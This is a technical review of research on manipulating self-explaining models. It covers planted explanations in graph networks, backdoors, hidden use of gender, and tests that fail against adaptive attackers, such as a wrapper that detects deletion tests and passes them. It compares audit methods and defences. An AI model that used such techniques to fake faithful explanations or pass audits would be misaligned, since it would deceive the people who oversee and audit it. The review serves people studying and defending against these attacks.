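The red and blue nodes determine the label, but neither colour ever appears in the explanation. Instead, the user sees a violet node as the reason for a positive label. A model that used only the green and violet nodes could do no better than guess, because both are in every graph. The pairing of colours with labels is also arbitrary. If the extractor and classifier both swapped green and violet, the model would be equally accurate, and the user would see a violet node as the reason for a negative label.

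An auditor might check whether small changes to the graph alter the explanation, as small input changes did in the prototype networks that Hoffmann and colleagues attacked. This model would pass that check because its explanation changes only when the majority changes, and then the label should change too. Stability under small changes is therefore no evidence that an explanation is faithful.

### Why the objective permits a code

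The proof, Theorem 1, concerns the true risk, the average value of the training objective over all the graphs that the data could contain. It assumes that every graph has one correct label and contains a particular set of nodes, one for each label. The extractor must select at least one node and must be "hard", meaning that each score is either 1 or the model's baseline value. Under these conditions, the true risk is as low as possible when the extractor selects the node assigned to the correct label and the classifier predicts the label from that node. The theorem covers five architectures: GSAT, LRI, GMT-lin, SMGNN and CAL.

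The proof relies on the fact that each objective adds one or more penalties to the prediction error. The code makes no errors, so only the penalties matter. SMGNN's main penalty is

λ × (sum of the relevance scores) / (number of nodes)

Suppose a graph has 30 blue nodes, 18 red ones, one green and one violet, and λ is 0.4, the value Azzolin and colleagues used for this task. Displaying only the violet node incurs a penalty of 0.4 × 1/50 = 0.008, which is the minimum because an explanation must contain at least one node. A more faithful explanation might show 19 blue nodes, just enough to outnumber the 18 red ones, but its penalty would be 0.4 × 19/50 = 0.152. The penalty is meant to keep explanations short and readable, but in this case it favours the false one.

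GSAT's penalty for a node with score p is

λ × [p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r))]

The penalty is zero if p equals the baseline r and −λ log r if p is 1. This task uses r = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, so each selected node adds a penalty of 0.12, and selecting one node is again the option with the lowest penalty. LRI has the same objective, and GMT-lin differs from GSAT only in its layers.

CAL does not penalize size. It trains one classifier on the explanation and another to be as uncertain as possible about the rest of the graph. It also requires the explanation to give the right label when combined with the rest of a different graph. If the network turns the rest of every graph into a vector of zeros, the code satisfies all three requirements perfectly.

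Miao and colleagues' guarantee does not obviously rule this out. It concerns patterns that correlate with the label in the data, and a node that appears in every graph doesn't correlate with anything until the extractor starts using it as a signal.

Few real data sets have a suitable node in every graph, so Azzolin and colleagues extended the result to larger patterns. Each label can have several patterns, as long as no pattern belongs to two labels and every graph contains at least one pattern for its own label. If none of these patterns is larger than the honest explanation, the code's true risk is no higher than the honest explanation's.

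The theorem only proves that such solutions exist. Training may find a different one, and small explanations are often good ones. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks where a positive label depends on whether a pattern is present, such as a particular group of atoms. The smallest part of the graph that gets the same label as the whole is then the pattern itself, and nothing elsewhere in the graph can overturn that label. But this result assumes that the classifier labels every graph correctly, including fragments. Ordinary training doesn't prevent a classifier from violating that assumption by labelling a lone violet node "more blue than red".

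### Planting the explanation

To plant an explanation, the attacker first chooses which nodes to display for each label, then trains the model to minimise

(prediction error) + (average mismatch over all nodes)

The mismatch is −log(score) for a planted node, meaning one the attacker wants displayed, and −log(1 − score) for any other. A planted node with a score of 0.1 adds 2.30 before averaging, and one with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11. Since only a few nodes in each graph are planted, Azzolin and colleagues multiplied the planted nodes' contribution by 10 or 100. They also switched off the model's usual penalties on explanations, which could have conflicted with the new term. The attack requires full control of the training, as in Pruthi and colleagues' gender experiment.

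During training, the attacker uses the correct label to decide which nodes to reward. A new graph comes without a label, so the extractor has to infer it from the whole graph before it can select the right nodes.

The researchers attacked GSAT, SMGNN and DIR, a model outside the theorem that always passes on a fixed share of the nodes. They used four data sets and deliberately planted explanations that had nothing to do with the task:

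- For RBGV, they planted the green and violet nodes.
- MNISTsp contains handwritten digits, converted into graphs whose nodes are small patches of the image. The planted explanation was a pair of background patches whose position depended on the digit.
- MUTAG contains 4,337 molecules. The planted explanation was the hydrogen atoms for molecules that cause mutations and the carbon atoms for the others.
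- SST2P contains short texts with a positive or negative tone, in which the words are nodes. The researchers gave every text exactly one comma and one full stop, and planted one for each tone.

The table shows accuracy before and after the attack, averaged over five runs. "Match" is an F1 score, out of 100, for how well the displayed nodes agree with the planted ones. The researchers computed it only on graphs the model classified correctly.

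| Data | GSAT: accuracy / match | DIR: accuracy / match | SMGNN: accuracy / match |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | 100.0% → 99.1% / 99.7 | 99.8% → 99.8% / 99.4 | 100.0% → 100.0% / 99.6 |
| MNISTsp | 94.7% → 93.8% / 93.6 | 41.8% → 94.7% / 96.3 | 89.9% → 95.3% / 94.9 |
| MUTAG | 80.6% → 79.6% / 95.0 | 76.1% → 77.5% / 92.6 | 79.2% → 78.2% / 94.9 |
| SST2P | 84.0% → 82.6% / 97.2 | 84.3% → 82.3% / 95.8 | 83.1% → 82.8% / 59.2 |

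The attack never lowered accuracy by more than two points. On the digits dataset, it raised DIR's accuracy by more than 50 points and SMGNN's by about five. Azzolin and colleagues suggest that learning to encode the label in the explanation can help a model predict the label. But the attacked models also trained without the usual penalties and for up to 1,500 passes through the data, compared with 200 for the ordinary models, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed.

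The only poor match was SMGNN on SST2P. The test texts are much shorter than the training texts, and the planted behaviour did not carry over well to them. On validation texts, which resemble the training texts, the match was 96.5. Even in the failed examples, the comma and full stop scored close to the maximum, and the words that mattered scored lower. Similarly, in some of its failures on digits, GSAT highlighted the wrong background patches but still hid the digit.

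### A planted explanation that looks right

A user would reject a comma as the reason for a text's tone, so Azzolin and colleagues also ran an experiment with a believable explanation. They coloured patches in two opposite corners of each digit image to represent a protected attribute such as gender, using a different colour for each digit. Then they trained GSAT and SMGNN to display only the digit and the patches next to it.

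On validation images, both models were at least 99.9% accurate, and their explanations matched the planted ones with F1 scores of 99.1 and 99.3. But when the researchers swapped an image's corner colours for those of another digit, accuracy fell to 3.4% for GSAT and 0.1% for SMGNN. Guessing would give about 10%, so the models were evidently following the colours rather than merely being confused by the change, and the researchers could steer the prediction by choosing the colours.

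The digit mattered too. When the researchers blacked it out and left the corners alone, accuracy fell to 8.7% and 9.6%. The explanation was therefore partly true, which would make the omission harder to notice.

The researchers did not trace how the colour reached the classifier. The extractor could have encoded it in small differences between the digit's scores. The corners could also have contributed directly, because these models use graded scores as weights, so a node just below the display threshold still counts a little. Either way, the result resembles the gender experiment, in which a word with hardly any visible weight could still affect the prediction.

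Agreement with human judgement is no better a test of faithfulness for graphs than for text. Miao and colleagues reported improvements of up to 20% over earlier methods on a measure of such agreement, but the manipulated models would score almost perfectly on that measure when classifying digits.

### Tests that a false explanation can pass

Researchers use deletion tests on graphs as well as text. The graph versions usually rerun the whole model, including the extractor, on a changed graph. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) describes two properties to test for. An explanation is sufficient if changes to the rest of the graph leave the prediction unchanged, and necessary if changes to the explanation alter the prediction. Researchers cannot try every change, so each test covers only certain kinds.

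Scores depend heavily on how the inputs are changed. The same paper proves that an explanation can get the best possible score on one test and the worst possible score on another of the same type. In an experiment with artificial graphs, GSAT's explanations scored 78 for sufficiency, while those of another model, LECI, scored 81. When the graphs were changed in a different way, GSAT scored 84 and LECI scored 82. The paper warns that a bank could exploit this by reporting a good faithfulness score without saying how it had changed the inputs.

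The counting model shows how a false explanation can go undetected. For a graph with more red nodes than blue ones, the model displays the green node as its explanation.

A necessity test deletes the green node. Without its signal, the classifier becomes completely uncertain, so the test counts the node as necessary. The node is necessary in the sense that the classifier depends on it, but this would be true of any signal that the extractor and classifier had learned to use, so necessity tests are poorly suited to finding codes.

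The simplest sufficiency test deletes everything except the green node. The remaining graph has no red or blue nodes. It counts as negative because blue isn't ahead, so the prediction stays the same and the green node passes. The violet node would fail this test, since deleting everything else would change the prediction from positive to negative. Both nodes would pass a test that deletes only edges, because that doesn't change the number of red or blue nodes.

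Azzolin and colleagues used their attacked models to compare such tests, since they knew that the explanations were false. They measured the rejection ratio, the share of explanations that a test marks as unfaithful:

rejection ratio = (number of explanations for which some permitted change alters the prediction) / (number of explanations)

This version applies to sufficiency tests, whereas a necessity test rejects an explanation if some permitted change leaves the prediction the same. Tests that made random changes were limited to 50 tries per graph. A change also counted as altering the prediction if it made the model highly uncertain.

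They also introduced a new sufficiency test, the Extension Sufficiency Test or EST. For a graph G with explanation R, its score is

EST(R, G) = the largest d(f(G), f(G′)) over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G

Here f is the whole model, d measures the difference between two predictions, and G′ is any graph that contains the explanation and possibly some of the rest. In practice, the program keeps all of R, keeps each node outside R with probability one half, then does the same with the remaining edges. It repeats this 50 times and reports the largest change in the prediction, because an average could hide one revealing deletion among many harmless ones.

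The table shows the percentage of false explanations that each test rejected, as a range over the three attacked models. A perfect test would reject 100%.

| Test and what it changes | RBGV | MNISTsp | MUTAG | SST2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid+: deletes the explanation | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| RFid+: deletes random edges in the explanation | – | 61–75 | 61–65 | – |
| Nec: deletes a set number of edges in the explanation | – | 44–55 | 53–57 | – |
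| Fid−: deletes everything else | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| RFid−: deletes random edges elsewhere | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Suf: replaces the rest with the rest of another graph | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| CF: randomly alters the relevance scores | 5–50 | 91–95 | 55–69 | 23–42 |
| EST: deletes random nodes and edges elsewhere | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

Fid+ did worst on molecules. Deleting the planted hydrogen or carbon atoms nearly always changed the prediction, so Fid+ accepted 95% to 96% of the false explanations as necessary. EST rejected 94% to 97% of them.

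A test could achieve a high rejection ratio by rejecting everything, so the researchers also trained models to display complete explanations. For a graph with a red majority, for example, the model had to show every red node, so that deleting anything else could not overturn the majority. EST rejected 1% to 7% of the complete explanations on RBGV and MNISTsp, but Suf rejected 35% to 93%, so Suf's 99% rejection ratio on digits and molecules is much weaker evidence that it can detect faked explanations.

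This check was not possible for molecules, because nobody knows exactly which atoms a complete explanation should contain. This leaves some doubt about EST's result on MUTAG. If half of a molecule's atoms and bonds are missing, what remains may be unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge that EST can reject faithful explanations in this way, but they preferred this to accepting false ones.

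### Why EST missed half the codes on two data sets

With unlimited tries, EST would reject both the green and the violet node in the counting model. Azzolin and colleagues proved that a full version of the test accepts an explanation only if no deletion elsewhere can change the label. But a graph with 90 red and blue nodes has 2⁹⁰ (about 10²⁷) possible combinations of nodes to keep, and the program tries 50.

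Whether 50 samples are enough depends on how close the numbers of red and blue nodes are. Suppose the model displays the green node as its explanation for a graph with 48 red nodes and 42 blue ones. If each node is kept with a probability of one half, blue nodes outnumber red ones in more than a fifth of the samples, so 50 samples will almost certainly expose the explanation. With 60 red nodes and 30 blue ones, blue nodes outnumber red ones in only about one sample in 2,000. Fifty samples then have about a 2.4% chance of exposing the explanation, and 100 samples have only about a 5% chance.

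This fits the results when the researchers gave EST more tries against GSAT on RBGV. EST's rejection ratio kept rising, to about 65%, while the other tests levelled off at around 17% or did not improve. The researchers suggest looking for better ways to choose the samples. For this task, deleting all the nodes of one colour would expose the code in a single try, but an auditor would have to think of doing that.

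The paper doesn't give a separate reason for the result on SST2P. One possibility is that each word's vector comes from a language model that has already processed the whole text, so the vector for an ordinary word may contain some of the text's tone. Random deletions would then rarely remove all the evidence of that tone.

EST requires 50 additional runs of the model for each explanation, whereas Fid+ and Fid− require one. For 1,000 graphs, that is 50,000 runs, which is feasible for small graph networks. The auditor needs to be able to submit altered graphs to the model but does not need its parameters.

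In the experiment with coloured corners, EST rejected only 50.7% of the believable explanations for SMGNN and 54.0% for GSAT. On SMGNN, Fid− did equally well and RFid− rejected none. These models were not trained to pass EST, so an attacker who prepared for the test might do better.

A model can also pass EST by displaying too much. EST detects explanations that omit something important, but it cannot detect irrelevant parts in an otherwise complete explanation, so a model that displays the whole graph always passes. Some necessity tests also fail to detect irrelevant parts. *Reconsidering Faithfulness* enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, and the score on one such test, RFid+, rose slightly, from 18 to 21. The score on the paper's own test, Nec, fell from 54 to 34, as it should when an explanation contains more irrelevant edges.

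### False explanations without an attacker

Azzolin and colleagues also trained the three models with their normal objectives, choosing settings that favoured small explanations. They set DIR to pass on 1% of nodes instead of 50% on RBGV, and 10% instead of 60% on SST2P. Accuracy fell by only about two points. The table gives averages over several runs, but the descriptions of what the models displayed come mostly from single runs or a few examples.

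| Data and model | Accuracy | What the explanations showed | Rejected by EST / Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV, DIR | 98.0% | The violet node for a red majority, usually one blue node for a blue majority | 70.2% / 27.7% |
| RBGV, SMGNN | 98.9% | The green and violet nodes for a red majority, nothing for a blue majority | 86.8% / 54.1% |
| RBGV, GSAT | 100.0% | A single red or blue node | 59.3% / 12.0% |
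| MNISTsp, SMGNN | 86.8% | Background | 99.5% / 68.9% |
| MNISTsp, GSAT | 94.7% | The digit and some background | 2.4% / 1.3% |
| MUTAG, GSAT | 80.6% | Common atoms that say little about mutations | 64.5% / 50.7% |
| SST2P, DIR | 82.5% | Punctuation and words like "the" | 49.5% / 37.8% |
| SST2P, SMGNN | 83.0% | Emotional words | 4.3% / 1.7% |
| SST2P, GSAT | 84.0% | The entire text | 0.0% / 0.0% |

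Some of these models developed the same kind of code that the researchers had planted in others. DIR, which the theorem doesn't cover, also did so, because a model allowed to pass on only 1% of a graph can hardly show a majority. Other models displayed sensible evidence, and a developer can't use the theorem to predict which outcome training will produce. The settings were chosen to encourage small explanations, so the table isn't an estimate of how common codes are in practice. But an auditor who finds a code can't conclude that the developer planted it, because codes can also develop without being planted.

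GSAT fails more mildly on RBGV. Its explanation is a single red node, which looks like reasonable evidence for a red majority but leaves out the other nodes the model must have counted. In one run, Fid− rejected 0.9% of these explanations and EST rejected 58.7%.

In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found another sign that pressure for short explanations can backfire. They ran models a second time on their own explanations and compared the new relevance scores with the old ones. The scores of unimportant edges often changed because their surroundings had, while those of important edges were usually stable. When the researchers strengthened SMGNN's penalty on explanation size, the scores of important edges also became sensitive to their surroundings. Accuracy was around 95–97% with weaker penalties but fell to 81% with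 the strongest.

They use the second run to clean up the explanation:

new score = old score × (1 − η × change in score)

The score can't fall below zero, and η sets the strength of the correction. The correction adds only about 4% to 6% to the computation, far less than EST, but it is meant to remove noise and would do little against a code. In the counting model, the explanation for the green node alone is the green node again, so its score would stay the same. The correction also never raises a score, so it can't bring back the red and blue nodes that the explanation left out.

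Some newer designs have no separate extractor. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) cites Azzolin and colleagues as evidence that extractor-classifier models can be unfaithful, and instead builds on models that add up separate contributions to the prediction. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) describes networks that act as a weighted sum of their input features, with weights that depend on the graph. The explanation consists of the contributions to that sum, so it comes from the computation that produced the prediction rather than from a selection made beforehand.

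## Which defences answer which attack

The right defence depends largely on what the attacker has to control, and the seven experiments differ widely in this.

| Case | What the attacker controls | What stays the same | What becomes false | A check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden use of gender (Pruthi and colleagues) | The training objective | Accuracy | The shading, which leaves gender words blank | Swap "she" for "he" and watch the prediction |
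| Moved prototype match (Hoffmann and colleagues) | The pixels of one image | The species | The part of the bird that matches | Compare the two patches by eye |
| Car prototypes (Baniecki and Biecek) | The stored prototypes and the last layer | Most of the accuracy | The pictures shown as typical of a species | Look for each prototype among patches of trusted photographs |
| Medical backdoor (Baniecki and Biecek) | The training and, later, an image | Most of the accuracy on clean images | The diagnosis and the evidence for it | Cover parts of the image and watch the diagnosis |
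| False findings (Sinha and colleagues) | The pixels of one image | The label | The list of findings | Have an expert compare the findings with the image |
| Misplaced rationale (Zhang, Kong and colleagues) | Words added to a text | The label, usually | The selected words | Read the text and delete the odd phrase |
| Planted subgraph (Azzolin and colleagues) | The training objective | Nearly all of the accuracy | The displayed nodes | Delete nodes outside the explanation |

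The moved match, the false findings and the misplaced rationale are input attacks on honestly trained models. The developer is usually a victim of such an attack and has good reason to make the model more robust. In the other four cases, someone has manipulated the model itself. That could be an outside supplier or the company under audit. A company that wants to hide its use of gender won't install a defence that would expose it, so someone else has to check the model.

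Training attacks also differ in how easy they are to find. The attention penalty, the car prototypes and the planted subgraphs change the explanations of ordinary inputs, so an auditor can look for them with any test set. A backdoor changes explanations only when the trigger is present, so testing ordinary inputs reveals little about it, as with input attacks.

### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training is the best-supported defence against input attacks on self-explaining models. It blocked most attempts to move a ProtoPNet match, and a form of it called RCL blocked most attempts to erase a concept. However, it made the models less accurate on ordinary bird photographs. Training also takes longer, because the program has to compute new attacks as the model changes.

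The developer has to train against attacks on the explanation as well as the prediction. When Zhang, Kong and colleagues trained text models to keep their labels under attack, attacks could still change which words the models selected as explanations about as easily as before. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) combines both aims. It adds constraints on a network's attributions, which are estimates of how much each part of the input matters, and reports a 37% gain in accuracy under attack for 16% more training time. Self-explaining models instead compute an explanation on the way to their prediction, so the result is only indirect evidence about them.

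The effect of adversarial training may also depend on the type of data. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that this training often makes image classifiers' features easier for people to interpret, but can make explanations less faithful for other kinds of data.

### Limiting how fast an explanation can change

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because an attack the developer didn't anticipate may still work. A Lipschitz limit on the encoder can give one. Under a limit of L, the encoder's output moves at most L times as far as its input. Khalid and Paaßen (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, applied such a limit to a simple prototype classifier, which gives each input the label of its nearest prototype. They proved that if no move of up to ε in the encoder's output can change the label, then no change of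 up to ε/L in the input can change it.

Suppose the encoder places a handwritten digit at distance 1.0 from the nearest prototype and 2.2 from the next one. Moving the digit's vector by r changes each distance by at most r, so the order can't reverse until r reaches (2.2 − 1.0)/2 = 0.6. If L is 2, meaning the vector moves at most twice as far as the image changes, an attacker has to change the image by at least 0.6/2 = 0.3 to reverse the order.

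That 0.3 is the length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Changing all 784 pixels of a 28 by 28 digit by just 0.011 gives a length of 28 × 0.011, or about 0.3. The guarantee is much harder to achieve for photographs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so Hoffmann and colleagues' limit of 8 brightness levels out of 255 allows a change of length up to 12.2. To rule out a swap in this example, L would have to be below 0.6/12.2, or about 0.05. Shrinking all the encoder's vectors wouldn't help, because the gap between the two prototypes would shrink too.

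Khalid and Paaßen's guarantee for the label also covers the explanation because they used one prototype per class, so the nearest prototype can't change without changing the label. ProtoPNet has several prototypes per species, so the best match could change even if the label were guaranteed. To guarantee the explanation as well, a developer would have to calculate the bound for the gap between the best match and the runner-up, whichever species they belong to.

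The main difficulty is keeping L small in a real network. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) points out that computing L exactly is intractable even for two-layer networks, and that the most stable network is useless because it gives the same output for every input. The paper's method adds random noise to each training image and penalises the encoder if its output moves more than L allows. This takes little compute, but random noise rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose, so the encoder may exceed the limit in that direction. The paper therefore describes its measured robustness as empirical rather than certified.

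On handwritten digits, their model, which combines prototypes with a Lipschitz limit, kept about 52.9% accuracy when an attack could change each pixel by up to 0.20. The accuracy of all the models without the limit essentially collapsed. The attack was PGD, the standard method that takes many small steps along the gradient. The same combination also did best in earlier tests by Khalid and Paaßen, which used a weaker one-step attack, but on photographs, changes that a person would ignore still altered the label.

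Better guarantees exist for predictions. Khan and colleagues cite a prototype classifier by Voráček and Hein (2022) that reached 80.3% accuracy on small photographs and had a proven guarantee for 40.5% of them. The guarantee uses an automatic estimate of how different two images look to people to measure changes to an image. An ordinary network with adversarial training got 71.6% right without an attack and 9.8% with one.

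### Limits tested on explanations

Shreekumar and colleagues put a Lipschitz limit on XSEC, their prototype model for security data, and attacked its explanations. XSEC explains its verdict on a website by scoring the importance of each feature, such as the length of the web address. The attack tried to change these scores without changing the verdict, which stayed the same for 99.55% of the samples. The original and altered explanations had a cosine similarity of 0.754, where 1 means identical proportions, compared with 0.131 for LIME, a common post-hoc method.

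The Lipschitz limit may explain only part of the robustness. An XSEC explanation is a weighted sum of a few fixed lists of features, one for each of the best-matching prototypes. An attacker can only change the weights or swap one list for another. If an explanation had three equally weighted lists of the same size with no features in common, swapping one would still leave a similarity of 0.67. Shreekumar and colleagues don't report the same test without the limit.

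XSEC's predictions were more stable than an adapted ProtoPNet's under PGD, which changed 52% of XSEC's labels and 84% of ProtoPNet's at the largest limit. The one-step attack at that limit changed slightly more of XSEC's labels (47%) than of ProtoPNet's (41%).

A Lipschitz limit can protect a list of concepts in the same way. Sridhar points out that with a limit of L, moving the concept scores by a given distance takes a pixel change of at least that distance divided by L. A bone-spur score of 0.9 must fall by 0.4 to cross the usual threshold of 0.5, so if L is 2, the pixel change must have a length of at least 0.2. But Sridhar gives no value for L, and the proposed defence has no term that keeps it small.

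The paper also claims that a larger change in the concept scores always takes a larger change in the pixels, but this doesn't follow. A model may respond so weakly to the pixels behind one concept that moving that concept's score by 0.1 takes a larger pixel change than moving another's by 0.5.

### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids the need to know L. The program makes many noisy copies of an input, lets the model label each one and takes a majority vote. A slightly altered input produces nearly the same collection of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a clear majority. The safe distance is

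R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. If σ is 0.10 and the vote is 90% to 10%, R is 0.05 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.13. The program estimates the vote shares from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

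Zhang and colleagues used this method to compare concept models with ordinary classifiers on generated pictures of birds. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each picture by adding noise to the list of numbers from which the generator draws it, and set the confidence level at 95%. The safe distance therefore refers to those numbers, not to pixels. The ordinary classifier generally had the larger safe distance. Smoothing helped when they attacked the models, and it helped more against stronger attacks.

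Zhang and colleagues also calculated how many concepts someone could switch on or off in the generator before the label might change. Both guarantees protect only the label, so neither would prevent the model from reporting a false bone spur alongside a correct arthritis grade. A developer could instead smooth each concept score and certify the presence or absence of a bone spur as a separate prediction. The method allows this, but they did not try it.

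### A stable explanation can still be false

All these limits prevent small changes to the input from causing large changes to the explanation, but they don't make the explanation faithful. For example, a model that always highlighted the first word of a text would have a perfectly stable explanation. Likewise, a Lipschitz limit on the bird classifier with car prototypes would only make it match the same eye to the same headlight more reliably.

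A stable explanation isn't good evidence that nobody has tampered with the input. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on classifiers of signals such as heart recordings that changes the label while keeping the explanation close to the original. On one artificial data set, the attack produced the label the attacker wanted in 84.8% of cases, and the explanation matched the correct one with a score of 0.845 out of 1. An ordinary attack produced the wanted label equally often, but its explanation score was 0.258.

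Random noise of the same maximum size almost never produced the target label, yet it gave a score of only 0.786. Someone watching for unstable explanations would have been more suspicious of the harmless noise than of the attack. These explanations came from a separate explainer, which makes it easier to change the label without changing the explanation. In a self-explaining model, some part of the computed explanation has to change with the label, but that change can be small and look innocent, as it was in the backdoored PIP-Net models.

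### Checks that need only the model's answers

An auditor who can submit inputs and see the predictions can test a claim that the model doesn't use a feature by changing only that feature and comparing the predictions before and after. This test works for any type of model and doesn't rely on the displayed explanation. Azzolin and colleagues used it to expose the digit classifiers that secretly used the corner colours.

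The auditor needs many pairs when the hidden feature has a small influence. If the feature decides one prediction in 50, the auditor needs 149 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one prediction change. Access to the model's probabilities would help, because swapping "she" and "he" may shift a probability without changing the label.

The auditor has to know which feature to change and then change every trace of it. For example, a biography may still mention a women's college after the pronouns have been changed. EST, the random-deletion test for graphs, doesn't require the auditor to guess the feature, but it misses many planted explanations.

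Testing a suspicious image by covering its corners also requires only the model's answers. Without such an image, the auditor has to search for the trigger.

### Checks that need access to the inside

Gradients make the search for a trigger more practical. The auditor can look for one small patch that changes the diagnosis on many scans, much as Zhang, Kong and colleagues looked for a phrase that worked on every text. However, they found such phrases in models that nobody had backdoored. A working patch is therefore poor evidence of a planted trigger unless similar clean models need a much larger patch. The search also misses triggers that change the whole image, such as a slight rotation.

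To audit a concept model, the auditor must be able to set the concept scores, which the design normally lets users do. One test is to fix every score at a chosen value and run many images through the model. The label should stay the same, because it is supposed to depend only on the scores. If it varies, information is bypassing the concepts.

The auditor can also edit one concept at a time and check whether the scores of the possible grades change. The final grade is less informative, since it may stay the same when other findings outweigh the edit. If removing a bone spur never changes any of the scores, the model is displaying a finding that it doesn't use.

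Neither test detects leakage through the decimals of the scores, because the auditor's values overwrite them. The auditor can get some indication of leakage by rounding all the scores to 0 or 1 and measuring the loss of accuracy, although decimals also express legitimate uncertainty. Editing one concept at a time would almost certainly miss a backdoor like CAT, which requires 20 concepts to have particular values. There are about 10²² ways to choose 20 concepts out of 116.

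An auditor with a prototype network's parameters and trusted training photographs can look for an exact match for each prototype, and can also repeat the whole projection. This would leave a network that had not been tampered with unchanged, but in the network with car prototypes it would replace every headlight with part of a bird. Repeating the projection would therefore also repair the network, although the auditor might have to retune the last layer to recover some accuracy.

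If the auditor has only different photographs of the same species, even prototypes that haven't been tampered with will move, and the auditor has to judge how much movement is suspicious. Repeating the projection also doesn't alter the encoder, so it wouldn't remove a backdoor there. PIP-Net has no stored prototypes to recompute, but the auditor can at least choose the illustrations, so that the developer can't select ones that make the model look good.

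### Retraining from the record

An auditor who has the complete training data, code and settings can retrain the model and compare the result with the developer's version. This would expose a term in the objective that the developer had left out of the record. For example, if an auditor retrained Pruthi and colleagues' LSTM without the penalty, the gender words would be heavily shaded again.

Smaller differences between a retrained model and the original may just reflect chance, because training starts from random values. Across five ordinary runs of the graph model DIR on handwritten digits, Azzolin and colleagues found an average accuracy of 41.8% with a standard deviation of 20.6 points. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the explanations are faithful, since graph and text models can develop private codes in ordinary training.

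Retraining a model from its recorded data can fail to expose a backdoor. If the data contains the altered images, retraining reproduces the backdoor and the two models agree. The record then helps only if someone inspects the images and their labels. If the developer has removed the altered images from the record, the retrained model won't have the backdoor. But the two models may still agree on every clean image, in which case an auditor who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't see the difference.

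### What people notice

Several of these checks end with a person looking at an explanation. HIVE (Kim and colleagues, 2022), a large study of how people judge visual explanations, compared prototype networks with the post-hoc method Grad-CAM. Baniecki and Biecek cite its findings on confirmation bias, the tendency to see the likeness one expects, which also makes a bird's eye seem to match a headlight. Baniecki and Biecek conclude that a model isn't shown to be interpretable just because users approve of its explanations.

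The small studies of shaded biographies and backdoored concept lists also gave discouraging results. To judge how far to trust human inspection, an auditor could mix known false explanations with real ones and count how many of the false ones the inspectors reject.

People can also correct a model after finding a fault. ProtoPDebug, by Bontempelli and colleagues (2023), uses human feedback to bring a network's prototypes closer to what people consider relevant. Baniecki and Biecek suggested it as a possible defence against manipulation but did not test it. The best evidence that such corrections can work comes from Nauta and colleagues' skin classifier, which recovered most of its lost accuracy after they disabled the prototypes for coloured patches.

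A reviewer of the backdoored skin classifier would have had no such clue, because its prototypes did not show the trigger. Letting reviewers edit is also risky, since a dishonest reviewer could remove the prototypes that reveal a problem.

### Attackers who know the defence

Tests tend to overestimate how well defences work. Khan and colleagues give the example of defensive distillation, a training method reported to cut the success rate of attacks to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2017) then designed an attack that succeeded against it every time. Croce and Hein (2020) later tested 49 published defences with a standard set of four attacks. Accuracy under attack was lower than originally reported for all but one defence. It was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 and more than 30 points lower for eight.

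Those defences protected predictions, and researchers have tested defences of explanations much less. A fair test needs an adaptive attacker, who not only has access to the parameters but also knows the defence and designs the attack to get around it. Suppose a defence makes the gradients nearly zero. A standard attack that follows the defended model's gradients would find no useful direction and fail, but an adaptive attacker would notice this and search without gradients.

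| Defence or check | Hardest test so far | Did the attacker adapt to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of ProtoPNet | The original attack, recomputed on the retrained network | No |
| RCL for concept models | The original attacks, recomputed | No |
| Lipschitz training (Khan and colleagues) | Three standard attacks on the prediction | No |
| XSEC (Shreekumar and colleagues) | A modified version of an existing attack on explanations | No |
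| SPECTRA (Sridhar) | Calculated changes to the concept scores and a few example images | No |
| ConceptGuard | Backdoors planted without regard to its groups | No |
| EST (Azzolin and colleagues) | Models trained to mislead, but not to pass the test | No |
| EVAL-X | A code made of sensible words | Yes, and the code passed |
| Deletion tests on text | A wrapper that recognises the test | Yes, and the wrapper passed |

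Only two of the checks faced an adaptive attacker, and Hsia and colleagues defeated both without elaborate methods. EST looks for predictions that change when random nodes are removed. It might well be vulnerable too, because a developer could add a training penalty for such changes. Shreekumar and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish robustness against adaptive attacks on explanations.

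A proven bound holds for every attack within the changes it covers, so those changes don't need this kind of testing. But its assumptions must hold for the actual network, and sampling a few noisy neighbours during training doesn't establish that they do.

A test that swaps a feature and checks whether the prediction changes is also hard to cheat. Hsia and colleagues' wrapper could detect a deletion test because a review with its important words missing looks unusual, but a biography with "he" in place of "she" looks like any other, so the model can't easily detect the swap. If the auditor tries enough pairs, the developer's only reliable way to pass is to stop the model from relying on those words. The model could still infer gender from a first name or the name of a college, so the auditor has to vary those as well.

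## What built-in explanations can prove in an audit of a large AI model

All seven experiments used small models that only had to choose a label or a grade. The largest was probably BERT, whose base version has about 110 million parameters. Large language models have billions of parameters and write text of any length. Nobody appears to have tried any of the seven attacks on a language model of that size, so any claim about what the attacks imply for such a model is an inference.

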